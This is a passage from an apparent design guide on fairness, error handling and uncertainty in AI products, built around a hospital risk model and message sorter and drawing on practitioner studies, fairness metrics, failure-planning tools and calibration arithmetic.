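A nurse can't tell from an explanation of one patient's high score whether the system overlooks patients from some groups more often than others. In their interviews with product teams for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treated fairness problems broadly, as cases in which a system performs differently for different groups in ways people may consider undesirable. As with explanations, a team then has to choose what to measure and make the result understandable to people who don't read metrics.

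### Four measures of the same model

Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in group A need help this year, and 20 of the 100 in group B do. In both groups the model flags 80% of the patients in need and 10% of the rest, so it flags 45 patients in group A and 24 in group B.

| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all patients whom the model flags | 45 of 100 (45%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
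| True positive rate | Share of patients in need whom it flags | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False positive rate | Share of the other patients whom it flags | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Precision | Share of flagged patients who are in need | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

A team that wants *equalised odds*, meaning equal error rates, will find nothing wrong here, because in both groups the model misses one in five patients who are in need and wrongly flags one in ten of those who are not. A team that wants *demographic parity*, meaning equal selection rates, will object that group A gets almost twice as many calls. A nurse may notice that a third of her calls to group B are unnecessary, compared with a ninth of her calls to group A.

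The conflict comes from arithmetic, so engineers can't remove it just by fixing a fault in the model. Precision depends on how common need is. If *p* is the share of a group in need, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, precision is *pT* ÷ (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). For group B, that is 0.16 ÷ 0.24. When two groups differ in *p*, equal error rates produce unequal precision unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

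Engineers could raise group B's precision to 89% by cutting its wrong flags from eight to two. But then the false positive rate would be 2.5% in group B and 10% in group A. They could instead equalise selection by flagging 45 people in each group, but only 20 people in group B need help, so at least 25 of those calls would be unnecessary. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) note in *Keeping Designers in the Loop* that desirable definitions of fairness often exclude each other in this way.

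### Choosing a measure with users and patients

The right measure depends on how a flag affects people. Yu and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica found that COMPAS was much more likely to misclassify African American defendants as high-risk than white ones. A wrong flag from COMPAS can help keep someone in jail, so false positives matter a great deal. At the hospital, a wrong flag means a few minutes on the phone, while a missed patient may end up in an ambulance. Equal true positive rates therefore seem the most sensible goal for the calls.

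A team that interviewed only nurses might choose differently. Suppose the nurses complain about unnecessary calls to group B, and the engineers respond by raising the score at which the model flags patients in that group. Wrong flags fall from eight to four and correct ones from 16 to 12. Precision rises to 75%, which the nurses will appreciate, but eight of the 20 patients in need now get no call. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes the same danger in predictive policing, where a researcher might consult the police who use a system but not the communities it affects.

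Patients may also know that the figures are wrong, since insurance claims understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Suppose ten more patients in group B need help but have no claims to show it, and the model flags one of them. The model has found 17 of 30 patients in need, or 57%, but the table still shows 80%. No fairness measure calculated from those claims could reveal the gap, but a conversation at a community clinic might, and the team could then check a sample of patients directly. Doubts about recorded need are also the best argument for looking at selection rates, which don't depend on records of who was in need.

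Research with users doesn't always support the change a team has in mind. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees worked on an image search that returned mostly white men for "CEO". The team tried to make the results more varied, but many users in its studies thought it unethical for the company to manipulate what it showed, because they saw image search as an objective view of society. The team still had to decide whether to show the world as it was or to offer something for everyone, but it now knew that it would have to explain the second choice.

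The team must also decide which groups to compare. An interviewee who worked on general machine-learning tools said that people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that the important division in essay-marking software may be between native and non-native speakers. Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* warns that considering one group at a time can hide harm to people who belong to several.

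In the best-known case, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit *Gender Shades*, which Holstein and colleagues cite, found unequal accuracy across such overlapping groups in commercial products that classify faces by gender. Averages can conceal this kind of disparity. Suppose a face detector misses 10% of young women and older men, but 30% of older women and young men. If the four groups are the same size, it misses 20% of women, men, young people and older people alike, so comparisons by gender or age alone show no difference.

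Checking the combinations takes a lot of data. Five ethnic groups, two genders and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a team that wanted 200 photographs of each would need 8,000. Many teams don't have the information to sort people into groups. For instance, companies that make software for American schools are often not allowed to collect pupils' ethnicity or gender. One hiring team built a tool to guess ethnicity and gender from names and internet addresses, found it unreliable, and decided not to use it.

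### Explaining trade-offs to people who don't read metrics

Yu and colleagues wanted designers and users to choose between models by seeing the trade-offs. They used ProPublica's data to rebuild a tool for predicting reoffending, and produced a family of models in which switching to one that treated two groups more equally always meant more errors overall. In one comparison of Black and white defendants, narrowing the gap between the groups from 158 errors to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or roughly three extra errors for each one taken off the gap.

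People explored the models with simple controls. One screen showed each defendant as a dot in one of four boxes for correct and incorrect predictions, and the other gave the same figures in sentences. The researchers recruited 301 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and analysed 286 responses. People who had used neither screen answered 37% of the questions about trade-offs correctly, compared with 56% for people who saw the dots and 66% for those who read the sentences. The difference between the two screens could be due to chance.

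There were only two such questions, so the percentages are rough. But people who had seen no screen rated their own understanding about as highly as those who had, with no significant difference between the conditions. A team that presents a trade-off to nurses should therefore ask them to work out what would happen to a particular patient instead of asking whether they understand.

When participants chose a model, 22% wanted the smallest possible gap between groups, 17% wanted the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. The researchers also interviewed six criminal justice experts, one of whom said the screen could make a trade-off clear but couldn't settle where to draw the line. Yu and colleagues suggest using voting rules or structured discussion to decide that. They did not test the method on designers. *Orbit* (2024) adds some evidence from a tool for designing systems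 that rank items by several objectives at once. Among its users, 91% said they found trade-offs easy to understand, compared with 50% of people working without it. But the study was not about fairness, and people were again judging their own understanding.

In their translation, Yu and colleagues also reported gaps as numbers of people instead of rates, because numbers are easier to explain. Their formula takes the larger of the gaps in missed cases and in wrong flags. The hospital's model misses ten patients in group A and four in group B, so its gap is six, and the screen would show it as unequal even though its error rates are the same for both groups. A sentence can convey both the counts and the rates: "In group B, 20 patients in every 100 need help; the system finds 16 of them, misses four, and has nurses phone eight others." If the same sentence for group A appeared beside it, a patient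 representative could compare the two without learning the word "precision".

### Who does the work in companies

Early research on how companies handle fairness found that teams mostly discovered problems by accident. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten companies and surveyed 267 more. About half of the survey respondents said it was very accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after release. One engineer said you find out about fairness problems "if someone raises hell online". Only 21% said their team gave fairness a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave none. The industry may be doing worse than these figures suggest, because people who care about fairness are more likely to answer a survey about it.

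Academic research at the time concentrated on correcting models, while practitioners looked first at the data. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a problem, 73% had collected more data. Collecting it can be difficult. An engineer working on essay marking needed high-scoring essays by African American students, but these were rare, and finding more meant paying people to mark essays that might not score highly. Another team's image-captioning software failed to recognise celebrities from some countries, and nobody on the team knew what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like.

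Changing the product was sometimes easier than changing the model. When an image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". The captions became vaguer, but the software could no longer make that mistake. This is a design decision, and a designer may be better placed than an engineer to judge how much users lose with vaguer captions.

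In a 2020 study, Madaio and colleagues tried to make such work depend less on chance. They developed a checklist through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. It covers six stages, from first idea to maintenance after release. At the prototype stage, for example, teams are asked to test with varied users and break the results down by group, even if the system already meets its fairness criteria. Most items are prompts for discussion rather than yes-or-no questions. The researchers took this approach from structural engineering, where checklists ensure that people meet to discuss risks, including some that nobody knew about beforehand.

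Practitioners hoped a formal process would protect people who raise problems. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel", and junior designers worried about their careers. Nurses felt more able to speak up after hospitals introduced surgical checklists. But surgeons at first refused to use those checklists, and airline pilots skipped items on theirs that seemed redundant, with disastrous results. The 2020 study recorded what practitioners wanted from a checklist but did not measure whether products became fairer.

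For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners to adapt the same checklist to their own projects, and found that somebody has to turn its general questions into tasks. One participant loved an item about who gains or loses power because of the system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" Most thought product managers should adapt the list, but few knew who would decide whether an item was complete. A data science manager found the discussion itself useful, saying that talking early about whether to include race in a model saved time later because the team could refer back to its reasons.

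*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including six data scientists and six UX practitioners. Data scientists tended to evaluate a model's output, while designers and product managers knew what worried customers but not how to measure it. Some participants took on *bridging* roles to connect the two groups. One product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations, in which colleagues went through false positives and false negatives for each use of the product. A data scientist in healthcare worked with UX researchers on a glossary that explained terms such as "equalised odds" through real situations. The hospital team could use the table above in the same way, with a nurse and a patient present.

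Others resorted to *piggybacking*, attaching fairness work to something the company already requires. After a company repeatedly rejected a data scientist's fairness checklists, the data scientist added the questions to the privacy assessment that every team had to complete before launch. Colleagues from other teams then got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too. A product manager scored models from one to ten because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores." Participants knew that a score leaves out much of what makes a product unfair to someone, and that a few questions on a privacy form may never become a proper review. Piggybacking on privacy also requires an existing privacy process, and everyone who did it worked at a company with more than 25,000 employees.

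Much of this labour was invisible to managers. An engineer at a small company wrote a crash course on fairness in her spare time, and it became standard material for new employees. As a woman of colour, she was uncomfortable having to lecture everyone on why fairness mattered. When a designer scheduled a second fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer last time. Everyone in the study had chosen to work on fairness, so it can't show how common such work is. But a company that relies on volunteers, as these did, risks losing the work when one of them changes jobs.

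### Users whom the screen excludes

Even when a model has equal error rates across groups, its interface can be one that only some people can use. Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, studied this kind of unfairness with three teams at universities and research organisations. One team was explaining how an AI system played a board game, another was warning grape growers about frost, and the third was planning a tool for scheduling irrigation.

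The teams used GenderMag, a method for finding *inclusivity bugs*, usability faults that affect some kinds of user more than others. It describes users by five problem-solving styles, such as their attitude to risk and how much information they gather before acting. All three teams chose a fictional user called Abi, who avoids risk, has less confidence with computers than her peers, and likes to read everything first. In earlier studies, women were more likely than men to have these styles, though many men have them too. At each step of a task, a team asks whether Abi would want to do it, take the right action, and know that it had worked.

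The teams found 83 bugs of six types and fixed 47 of them. The most common type, with 27 cases, was output that Abi would struggle to interpret. On the irrigation screen, a plot marked only "OK" might lead her to check the sensor graphs for reassurance and never reach the dry plot that needed water. On another graph, moving the cursor over a small rectangle revealed when to irrigate. Abi had no reason to try this, so the team replaced the rectangle with a picture of a tap.

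A separate experiment with 69 people tested the game team's changes. Those who used the new version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, and the gap between men and women narrowed, but they were no better at predicting the AI's next move. This is direct evidence for one product, but the bugs the other teams found are predictions about an imaginary user, made in sessions that included researchers. Nobody repeated the exercise with a confident user who likes to experiment, and such a user might find the added explanations tedious.

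After several sessions, the game team pointed out that when ordinary software goes wrong, either the user or the interface is at fault, but with AI "there is a third possibility, and that is that the AI is wrong". Until then, none of the teams had considered that Abi might doubt the output. The researchers therefore changed the method so that teams asked what she would do if she believed the AI and if she didn't. One member of the frost team said, "The assumption is that you believe me," after the team discovered that a grower who doubted the AI had nothing to click on.

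Two teams used this version for one session each and found 17 bugs, but two sessions are too few to show that it works better in general. This version also has teams examine Abi's doubts without checking whether they are justified. A team using it at the hospital could find that a cautious nurse has no way to question a score of 20%, but wouldn't find that the model misses patients in group B.

### Open-ended answers

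If a language model only sorts the hospital's messages, the team can count errors for each group as before. Fairness is harder to measure in a chat window for patients, because there is no fixed set of decisions to count. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, lists several ways text can be unfair. A model may refuse some people's requests more often, lecture them where it would answer others neutrally, or describe them in stereotypes. The usual test is to send the same request many times, changing only the person's identity.

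*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) looks separately at whether people get an answer and how they are treated in it. It first sorts replies into full refusals, partial refusals and answers, then compares their tone. For example, two patients who ask about a painkiller might both get an answer, but one might be friendly and the other discouraging. Counting refusals alone would not reveal this difference. The method looks for particular words and phrases, which makes it easy to repeat, but the paper acknowledges that it can't fully capture how people perceive a reply.

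Comparing tone isn't enough, because two equally polite answers can recommend different things. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) presents FiSCo, a method that compares the claims in long answers to different groups. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, FiSCo also measures how much answers vary within each group. Suppose answers to patients in the same group share 70% of their claims on average. If answers to patients in different groups share 68%, the difference may well be chance, but if they share only 40%, the patient's group is probably affecting the advice.

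The hospital would do better to base its test questions on real messages, with patients' permission and their names removed, than on sentences its engineers invent. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that a test built from sentence templates can't reveal stereotypes involving words outside those templates.

A clinician has to judge which differences in the assistant's answers are justified, since chest pain may call for different advice at 25 and at 75. Identical answers can also be unfair. Telling every patient to drive to a clinic across town fails those without a car. Swapping names in a prompt won't uncover this problem, but interviews with patients probably would.

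### Making a harmful product look fair

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they can make a harmful product look acceptable. If the hospital used the model to cancel follow-up visits for everyone it doesn't flag, ten patients in group A and four in group B would lose a visit they needed. That is 20% of the patients in need in each group, so the table of fairness measures would be the same as for the phone calls. The measures compare groups, but don't show whether patients would be better off without the product. A team has to ask whether they would be before development, when it can still reject the idea.

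In 2020, Madaio and colleagues discussed "ethics washing", a public commitment to ethics without action behind it. Some practitioners in their study feared that a checklist would encourage teams to tick boxes, as earlier software security checklists had done, or to game any numerical target. The researchers therefore left out numerical targets, which makes the list harder to game but also lets a team discuss every item earnestly and launch the product anyway. One of Yu and colleagues' participants became suspicious for a related reason, after seeing that someone could adjust the controls to produce almost any result they wanted.

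Under the checklist, teams should consider abandoning development if they can't reduce a harm, and shutting down a released system if it no longer meets their fairness criteria. Whether anyone would do either depends on who has the authority, and the practitioners in the 2024 study were unsure who did. Accessibility offers a more hopeful precedent. One practitioner recalled that teams at first wouldn't delay a launch over accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping".

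The hospital could make it harder to run its process just for show by setting a limit before it sees any results. For instance, it might decide to suspend the system if the system misses more than 30% of patients in need in any group, and check this against a sample of patients as well as the claims. Someone outside the product team would need the power to enforce the limit. A team could still choose a convenient limit, but patients and nurses who had helped set it could see if it later changed.

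## How can designers plan for errors and fragile behaviour?

A system can miss the same share of patients in every group and still miss many patients, so the hospital also has to plan for its errors. In ordinary software, a web form can flag an impossible email address because a developer wrote a rule for that case. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, contrast such software with AI systems, whose errors are less predictable and can be hard to diagnose. Often no rule marks a model's answer as wrong, so a wrong answer looks just like a right one on the screen.

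### Three things people call an error

The language model sorts patients' messages into "urgent", "routine" and "wrong department". A patient describes crushing chest pain in plain English, as many others have, and the model labels her message "routine". This is a model error, because the output is wrong for the kind of input the system's makers designed it to handle.

Now suppose the model handles that message correctly but fails when the patient misspells half the words, writes in Spanish or sends a photo of a handwritten note. This is a problem of *robustness*, which is how well a system keeps working when inputs, wording, users or conditions change.

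Users sometimes mistake a correct output for an error. A nurse opens a message labelled "urgent" and finds a request for tablets that run out tonight. The label fits the hospital's definition, but she uses the word only for emergencies and concludes that the sorter is unreliable. *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of design guidance from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, calls such cases *context errors*. The system works as intended, but its makers explained it badly or misjudged what the user wanted. In one of the chapter's examples, a travel app suggests fun activities to someone who has booked a trip to a family funeral.

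These problems need different repairs, so it helps to tell them apart. Engineers might fix the chest pain error with better training examples. To fix the failure on misspelt messages, they might first collect some misspelt messages to test on. The nurse's problem may need only a new label, such as "answer today".

Average accuracy can hide all of them. The sorter would score 97% on 1,000 messages if it labelled everything "routine" and only 30 were urgent. It would also score 97% if it got 99% of 950 typed messages right but only 60% of 50 photographed notes. The nurse's complaint doesn't lower the figure, because the label she objects to counts as correct.

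### One right answer is weak evidence

The best current models score about 97% on easy questions, but they are less dependable than that score suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or layout.

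Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how consistent each model was, meaning how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 out of 16. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they met this stricter standard for only 86% of families on average. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 about 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on consistency.

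The top models seem to fail mostly on the same questions each time, rather than at random. If a model that was right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it instead always passed or always failed a given question, it would get 89% of families right (0.97⁴). The top models got 86% right, which is much closer to the second figure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

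A "try again" button is little use when a failure repeats. Rewording the question is more promising. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, and when one of the better models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed just one of them. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, yet the models got the other three questions wrong on only 11 of 324 tries. The same pattern means that a prompt that worked once in a designer's test may fail when a patient phrases it differently.

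Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so their figures don't give the error rate for everyday requests. The figures also don't show that people are more consistent, because people answered only the original questions, not the variants. They got 91% right without a calculator or other aids.

The small errors that make long agent tasks unreliable also add up in short ones. A booking that takes ten independent steps, each 95% reliable, succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This estimate would not hold if the same failure kept recurring. An agent that always misreads one clinic's calendar might complete far more than 60% of its bookings overall, while failing nearly everyone who needs that clinic.

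*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the consequences are). It argues that more capable agents are not automatically more reliable, and Kelly and colleagues cite it as finding that consistency and robustness have improved more slowly than accuracy. For agents that change things in the world, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and recommends judging the whole sequence of actions as well as the result. An agent that books the wrong clinic, cancels and then books the right one has reached the correct result, but the patient may have received three contradictory messages.

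### Listing language failures before building anything

Many teams don't look for failures until late in development. For *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook*, Hong, Fourney and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 practitioners who worked on language technology at a large company. The practitioners' teams often made no prototypes, or prototyped only the ideal case, because they lacked tools and had tight schedules.

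The AI Playbook is meant to make it easier for teams to consider how a system might fail. A team using the current version, Microsoft's *HAX Playbook*, answers a few questions about its planned system and gets a list of likely successes and failures. It can then export these to its task-tracking software, so that someone has to design for each failure or test it before release. The tool also explains how to simulate these failures in early user tests. Teams can use it before they have a model because some failures are common to most language systems.

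*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) adapts failure categories used by Hong and colleagues, which cover the stages of a request from beginning to end. Suppose a patient phones an automated line to move an appointment to the fifteenth. The line might not detect that she has started speaking (attention), or it might transcribe "fifteenth" as "fiftieth" (perception). It might capture her words correctly but cancel the appointment (understanding), or move it correctly but read back the wrong date (response). A designer could address the perception error by having the line repeat the date, but that wouldn't help a patient whose speech was never detected.

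The voice assistant researchers first looked for failures in existing datasets. Models tested on such data made errors about 10% of the time, but only in understanding and response, because the data left out failures that happen before the system captures a request. The researchers had to collect failures from members of the public instead. A product team that relies on a model's test score would also miss these earlier failures.

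In their evaluation, Hong and colleagues found that the Playbook could encourage teams to prioritise failures alongside ideal cases, give them a standard way to describe those failures, and serve as a boundary object between designers, data scientists and engineers. These effects on teamwork are promising, but they don't show that the finished products failed less. Microsoft offers the Playbook as a preview for products such as chat and text prediction, so a team building an agent would probably have to add many of the ways an agent's actions can fail.

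### Failure-driven design with a real model

A general list can't show how one particular model behaves. Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023), in *fAIlureNotes*, wanted designers to find out by trying the model on their own users' material before designing any screens. They first interviewed ten UX researchers, designers and product managers, who averaged about five years of work with AI. Most tried to foresee failures without using the model. They brainstormed, pretended to be the AI in front of users, or, in one designer's case, read science fiction. Several released a first version quickly and learned from complaints, which means they may discover only after release that the design depends on something the model can't do.

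The interviewees then tried a ready-made object detector, a model that draws boxes around things in a picture and names them. They imagined using it in an app that teaches foreign words from photos. One uploaded a photo of a croissant, which the model labelled "cat" because "croissant" was not among the categories it was trained on. Another wanted to teach plurals and was disappointed that the model couldn't produce one for a picture of several apples. The app would have failed a beginner learning the language, even though an engineer might say the model had made no error, since nobody had trained it to produce plurals.

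The researchers' tool, fAIlureNotes, has a separate screen for each part of the work. The designer starts by describing users and situations, such as Tom, a tourist on a walking tour of Berlin, and uploads or generates pictures Tom might take. On the next screen, she chooses a picture of a taxi, draws a box around the taxi and types the label she expects. She runs the model only after this. It labels the taxi "car" and also finds a second car in the background.

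The tool compares the two sets of boxes. It marks "car" as a false detection, notes that "taxi" is outside the model's categories, and marks the background car as unnecessary. The designer rates how much each of these would matter to Tom, perhaps five out of seven for the taxi and one for the background car. After a failure like this one, the tool might suggest trying an object from one of the model's categories next. After a success, it might suggest something harder, such as the same object at night, and it can also rotate, blur or darken the picture.

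On the last screen, the designer sees the results for each type of user and groups the failures by what the app could do about them. If several rotated pictures failed, she might write that the app should ask users to hold the camera straight. Grouping failures by remedy is probably the most useful idea in the tool, because it turns the model's faults into design tasks.

Ten other practitioners tried both fAIlureNotes and the model's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where they could read the documentation and test the model on pictures. With fAIlureNotes, all ten wrote down design ideas, averaging 1.6 groups of failures and 1.4 remedies. With the Hugging Face page, nobody wrote any, though five talked about patterns they had noticed. Testing a picture took roughly six minutes with fAIlureNotes, about a minute longer than with the Hugging Face page.

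This comparison somewhat favours fAIlureNotes, which came with a detailed walkthrough and a canvas for notes, while the ordinary page had nowhere to save results. A blank document and a reminder to write things down might have narrowed the gap. The study was also small, each session lasted an hour, and no engineer checked whether the groups of failures made sense.

The most common mismatch, at 56%, was an unnecessary detection, which may be accurate, like the car behind the taxi. Much of what the tool recorded as failure therefore depended on the designer's expectations. This makes the tool good at catching context errors, provided that those expectations match the users'. One participant wanted a way to tell the tool that something wasn't an error after all.

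A current general-purpose model can easily name a croissant, but counting is still a weakness. Miscounted objects accounted for 23% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. Moore and colleagues expected that generative models would need different categories of failure, since nobody can draw a box around the correct answer to an open question. A designer can still work in the same order, first writing down what a good reply to a patient would contain and then reading the model's reply, which makes her less likely to accept whatever it produces.

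### Graceful failure at the hospital

Some failures will reach users however well a team prepares. Google PAIR uses the term "graceful failure" to mean that a system should then avoid harming people and let them continue what they were doing. In its *Errors + graceful failure* worksheet, a team spends about an hour collecting examples of errors. For each one, the team records what the user sees, how much is at stake, where the error comes from and what the user can do next. The hospital's team could do this for its message sorter and booking agent, and the resulting design decisions would be fairly ordinary.

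A nurse who finds an urgent message among the routine ones should be able to relabel it with one tap. The message should move immediately, whether or not engineers use her correction to improve the model. If they do use it, they should account for the fact that nurses correct only what they read. Nurses will open the "urgent" pile first and find the routine messages in it, while urgent messages in the other pile remain unread. A model retrained on those corrections could learn to label fewer messages "urgent" and miss more of the urgent ones, which is more dangerous than labelling routine messages "urgent".

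The agent can undo only some of its actions. It can cancel an appointment it booked by mistake, but it can't unsend a message that the patient has read. The designer can reorder the steps so that the agent books the appointment, checks the booking system's confirmation, and only then writes to the patient. She could also hold each message for ten minutes so that a nurse can stop it.

When the system can't handle a request, a person has to take over. Microsoft advises that a chat assistant ask users to repeat a request no more than twice. The second time, the assistant should offer specific options, and if that fails, it should hand the conversation to a human. Asking once is reasonable because a reworded question often succeeds. Google PAIR adds that whoever takes over must know what the situation is, what to do next and how to do it. A receptionist who receives only "chat transferred" would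 have to ask the patient to start again. This fallback also requires the hospital to keep receptionists available, so cutting their hours because the assistant works well would remove part of its safety design.

The hospital can also give the system less to do. It might limit the patients' chat window to appointments and directions, and have it refer questions about medicines to a pharmacist. It might also bar the model from sorting photographed notes. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. With one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. Paying for a slower, more thorough setting would therefore probably not solve the problem with the notes. Asking patients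 to type, or passing photos straight to a nurse, would avoid it, though some patients who can't easily type will wait longer.

Guidance like Google's is most useful once a team has decided what to build. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, interviewed 31 practitioners about the guidebook that contains the chapter on errors. The practitioners used it to solve design problems, teach colleagues and communicate between professions, but wanted more help with choosing and framing ideas. Better error handling, such as an undo button, would not make it sensible to cancel follow-up visits based on the hospital's risk score.

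### Failures nobody thought to look for

Designers can find only the failures they think to look for, which limits all this planning. The person who tested a croissant had to think of a café. Intuition is also a poor guide to where a model will fail. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 types of easy question, and models tended to do better on the types that people found harder (the correlation was −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak.

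Teams can partly get around this by varying inputs systematically instead of imagining failures one at a time. The hospital could take 50 real messages, with permission and without names, and write three variants of each: one misspelt, one much longer and one in another language. Running each version four times gives 800 labels to check, and the team doesn't have to predict which will be wrong. Testing with different kinds of users also helps, because they bring situations the team hasn't thought of, and it reveals gaps in error rates between groups.

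A list of failures should then grow as results come in. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) tested a chat agent on simulated users, which were programs with goals to pursue. It started with five categories of failure from known problems, such as invented facts and slow replies. The first ten test runs led to five more, including generic answers and actions that failed, so half of the final list came from looking at results. The review covered about 200 failed conversations. The last eight runs produced no new category, although this may only mean that these simulated users could not expose other kinds of failure. One of the new categories covered simulated users that acted out of character, which is a fault in the test and not in the agent.

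Real use reveals other unexpected failures. *EduWild* (2026) examined conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up, reading each one alongside the teacher's instructions. It drew failure categories from earlier research and revised them against the conversations, ending with 29. The instructions matter because a reply can look excellent to someone who hasn't seen them. For example, a clear and correct solution is a failure if the teacher told the chatbot to give only hints.

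Google PAIR recommends that teams keep monitoring after release, through customer service reports, social media, surveys, interviews and measurements in the product. Most of these channels depend on somebody noticing a problem, so they can miss what Google PAIR calls *background errors*, which neither the user nor the system detects, such as a wrong search result that the user believes. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) similarly distinguishes visible from invisible failures in chat assistants. In a visible failure, the user objects or repeats the request, whereas in an invisible one she may thank the assistant and leave with a wrong answer. A single conversation can contain both, for instance if the user corrects a fact but doesn't notice that the assistant ignored one of her requirements.

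The hospital therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the sorter works, so somebody has to read a random sample of the messages labelled "routine". If 1% of them are really urgent, reading 100 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, and reading 300 gives a 95% chance. Repeating this every month would also show whether the sorter had got worse, for instance because patients had started writing differently or a supplier had replaced the model. Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to someone, so before release the hospital could run the sorter for a few weeks without showing anyone its labels, and compare them with the receptionists' decisions.

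Sampling is unlikely to catch very rare failures. If one routine message in 10,000 is a missed emergency, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that agents' failures are often like this, mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. Narrow permissions, like those of the dental clinic's agent, are more useful than any list of possible failures because they limit the damage even when nobody has foreseen the cause.

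## How should a product show that its AI is unsure?

Reading a random sample of messages is a slow way to find mistakes, because the hospital's sorter labels most messages correctly. If the screen showed which labels were doubtful, nurses could read those messages first. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means users follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A display that makes people trust every label a little less doesn't achieve this.

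In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) describe how a team has to measure uncertainty, communicate it to the people concerned, and help them use it in their decisions. Each step depends on the one before, so if the measurement is wrong, even a clear display gives people false information.

### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient an 8% risk of an emergency this year. Even a perfect model might not be able to make a more certain prediction from the same records. Of 100 patients with identical records, eight may have an emergency and the rest may not, because of things the records don't contain, such as an icy pavement. This noise is called data uncertainty, or *aleatoric* uncertainty. More records of the same kind won't reduce it, but a different kind of information might, such as a more reliable clinical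 test.

The model's 8% estimate may also be wrong. If it learned from very few patients like her, the true figure could be 3% or 13%. This lack of knowledge is called model uncertainty, or *epistemic* uncertainty, and training on more patients like her would reduce it. On a screen, the 8% shows the noise, and a range around it, such as 3% to 13%, shows the model uncertainty.

Engineers can estimate that range with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained in different ways. If five models predict 7%, 8%, 8%, 8% and 9%, their predictions are close. If they predict 3%, 5%, 8%, 11% and 13%, the average is still 8%, but the data evidently allow several answers. Bhatt and colleagues rated ensembles among the best methods for neural networks but also among the most computationally demanding, because engineers have to train and run every model.

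An ensemble can't reveal a gap that all its members share. The five models would learn from the same insurance claims, so they could agree closely on a low score for a patient who is ill but rarely sees a doctor.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of 100 patients with a score of 20%, about 20 should have an emergency. The scores are too low if 35 do and too high if 10 do.

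Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, because nurses also need scores that separate the patients who will have an emergency from those who won't. Of the hospital's 10,000 patients, 500 will have an emergency. A model that gave every patient a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but nurses couldn't use it to decide whom to phone. The model that flags 1,000 patients, including 250 of those 500, could be just as well calibrated if it gave flagged patients a 25% risk and everyone else about 3%.

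A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients with a score of 20% are over 65, and 19 of those 80 have an emergency. Only one of the 20 younger patients does. The score matches the rate across all 100 patients, but it is four times too high for the younger group, whose rate is 5%.

Engineers often summarise the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy as *expected calibration error*. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group. Suppose a chat assistant gives 100 answers. It attaches 90% confidence to 60 of them, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13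 points.

### What a language model's confidence measures

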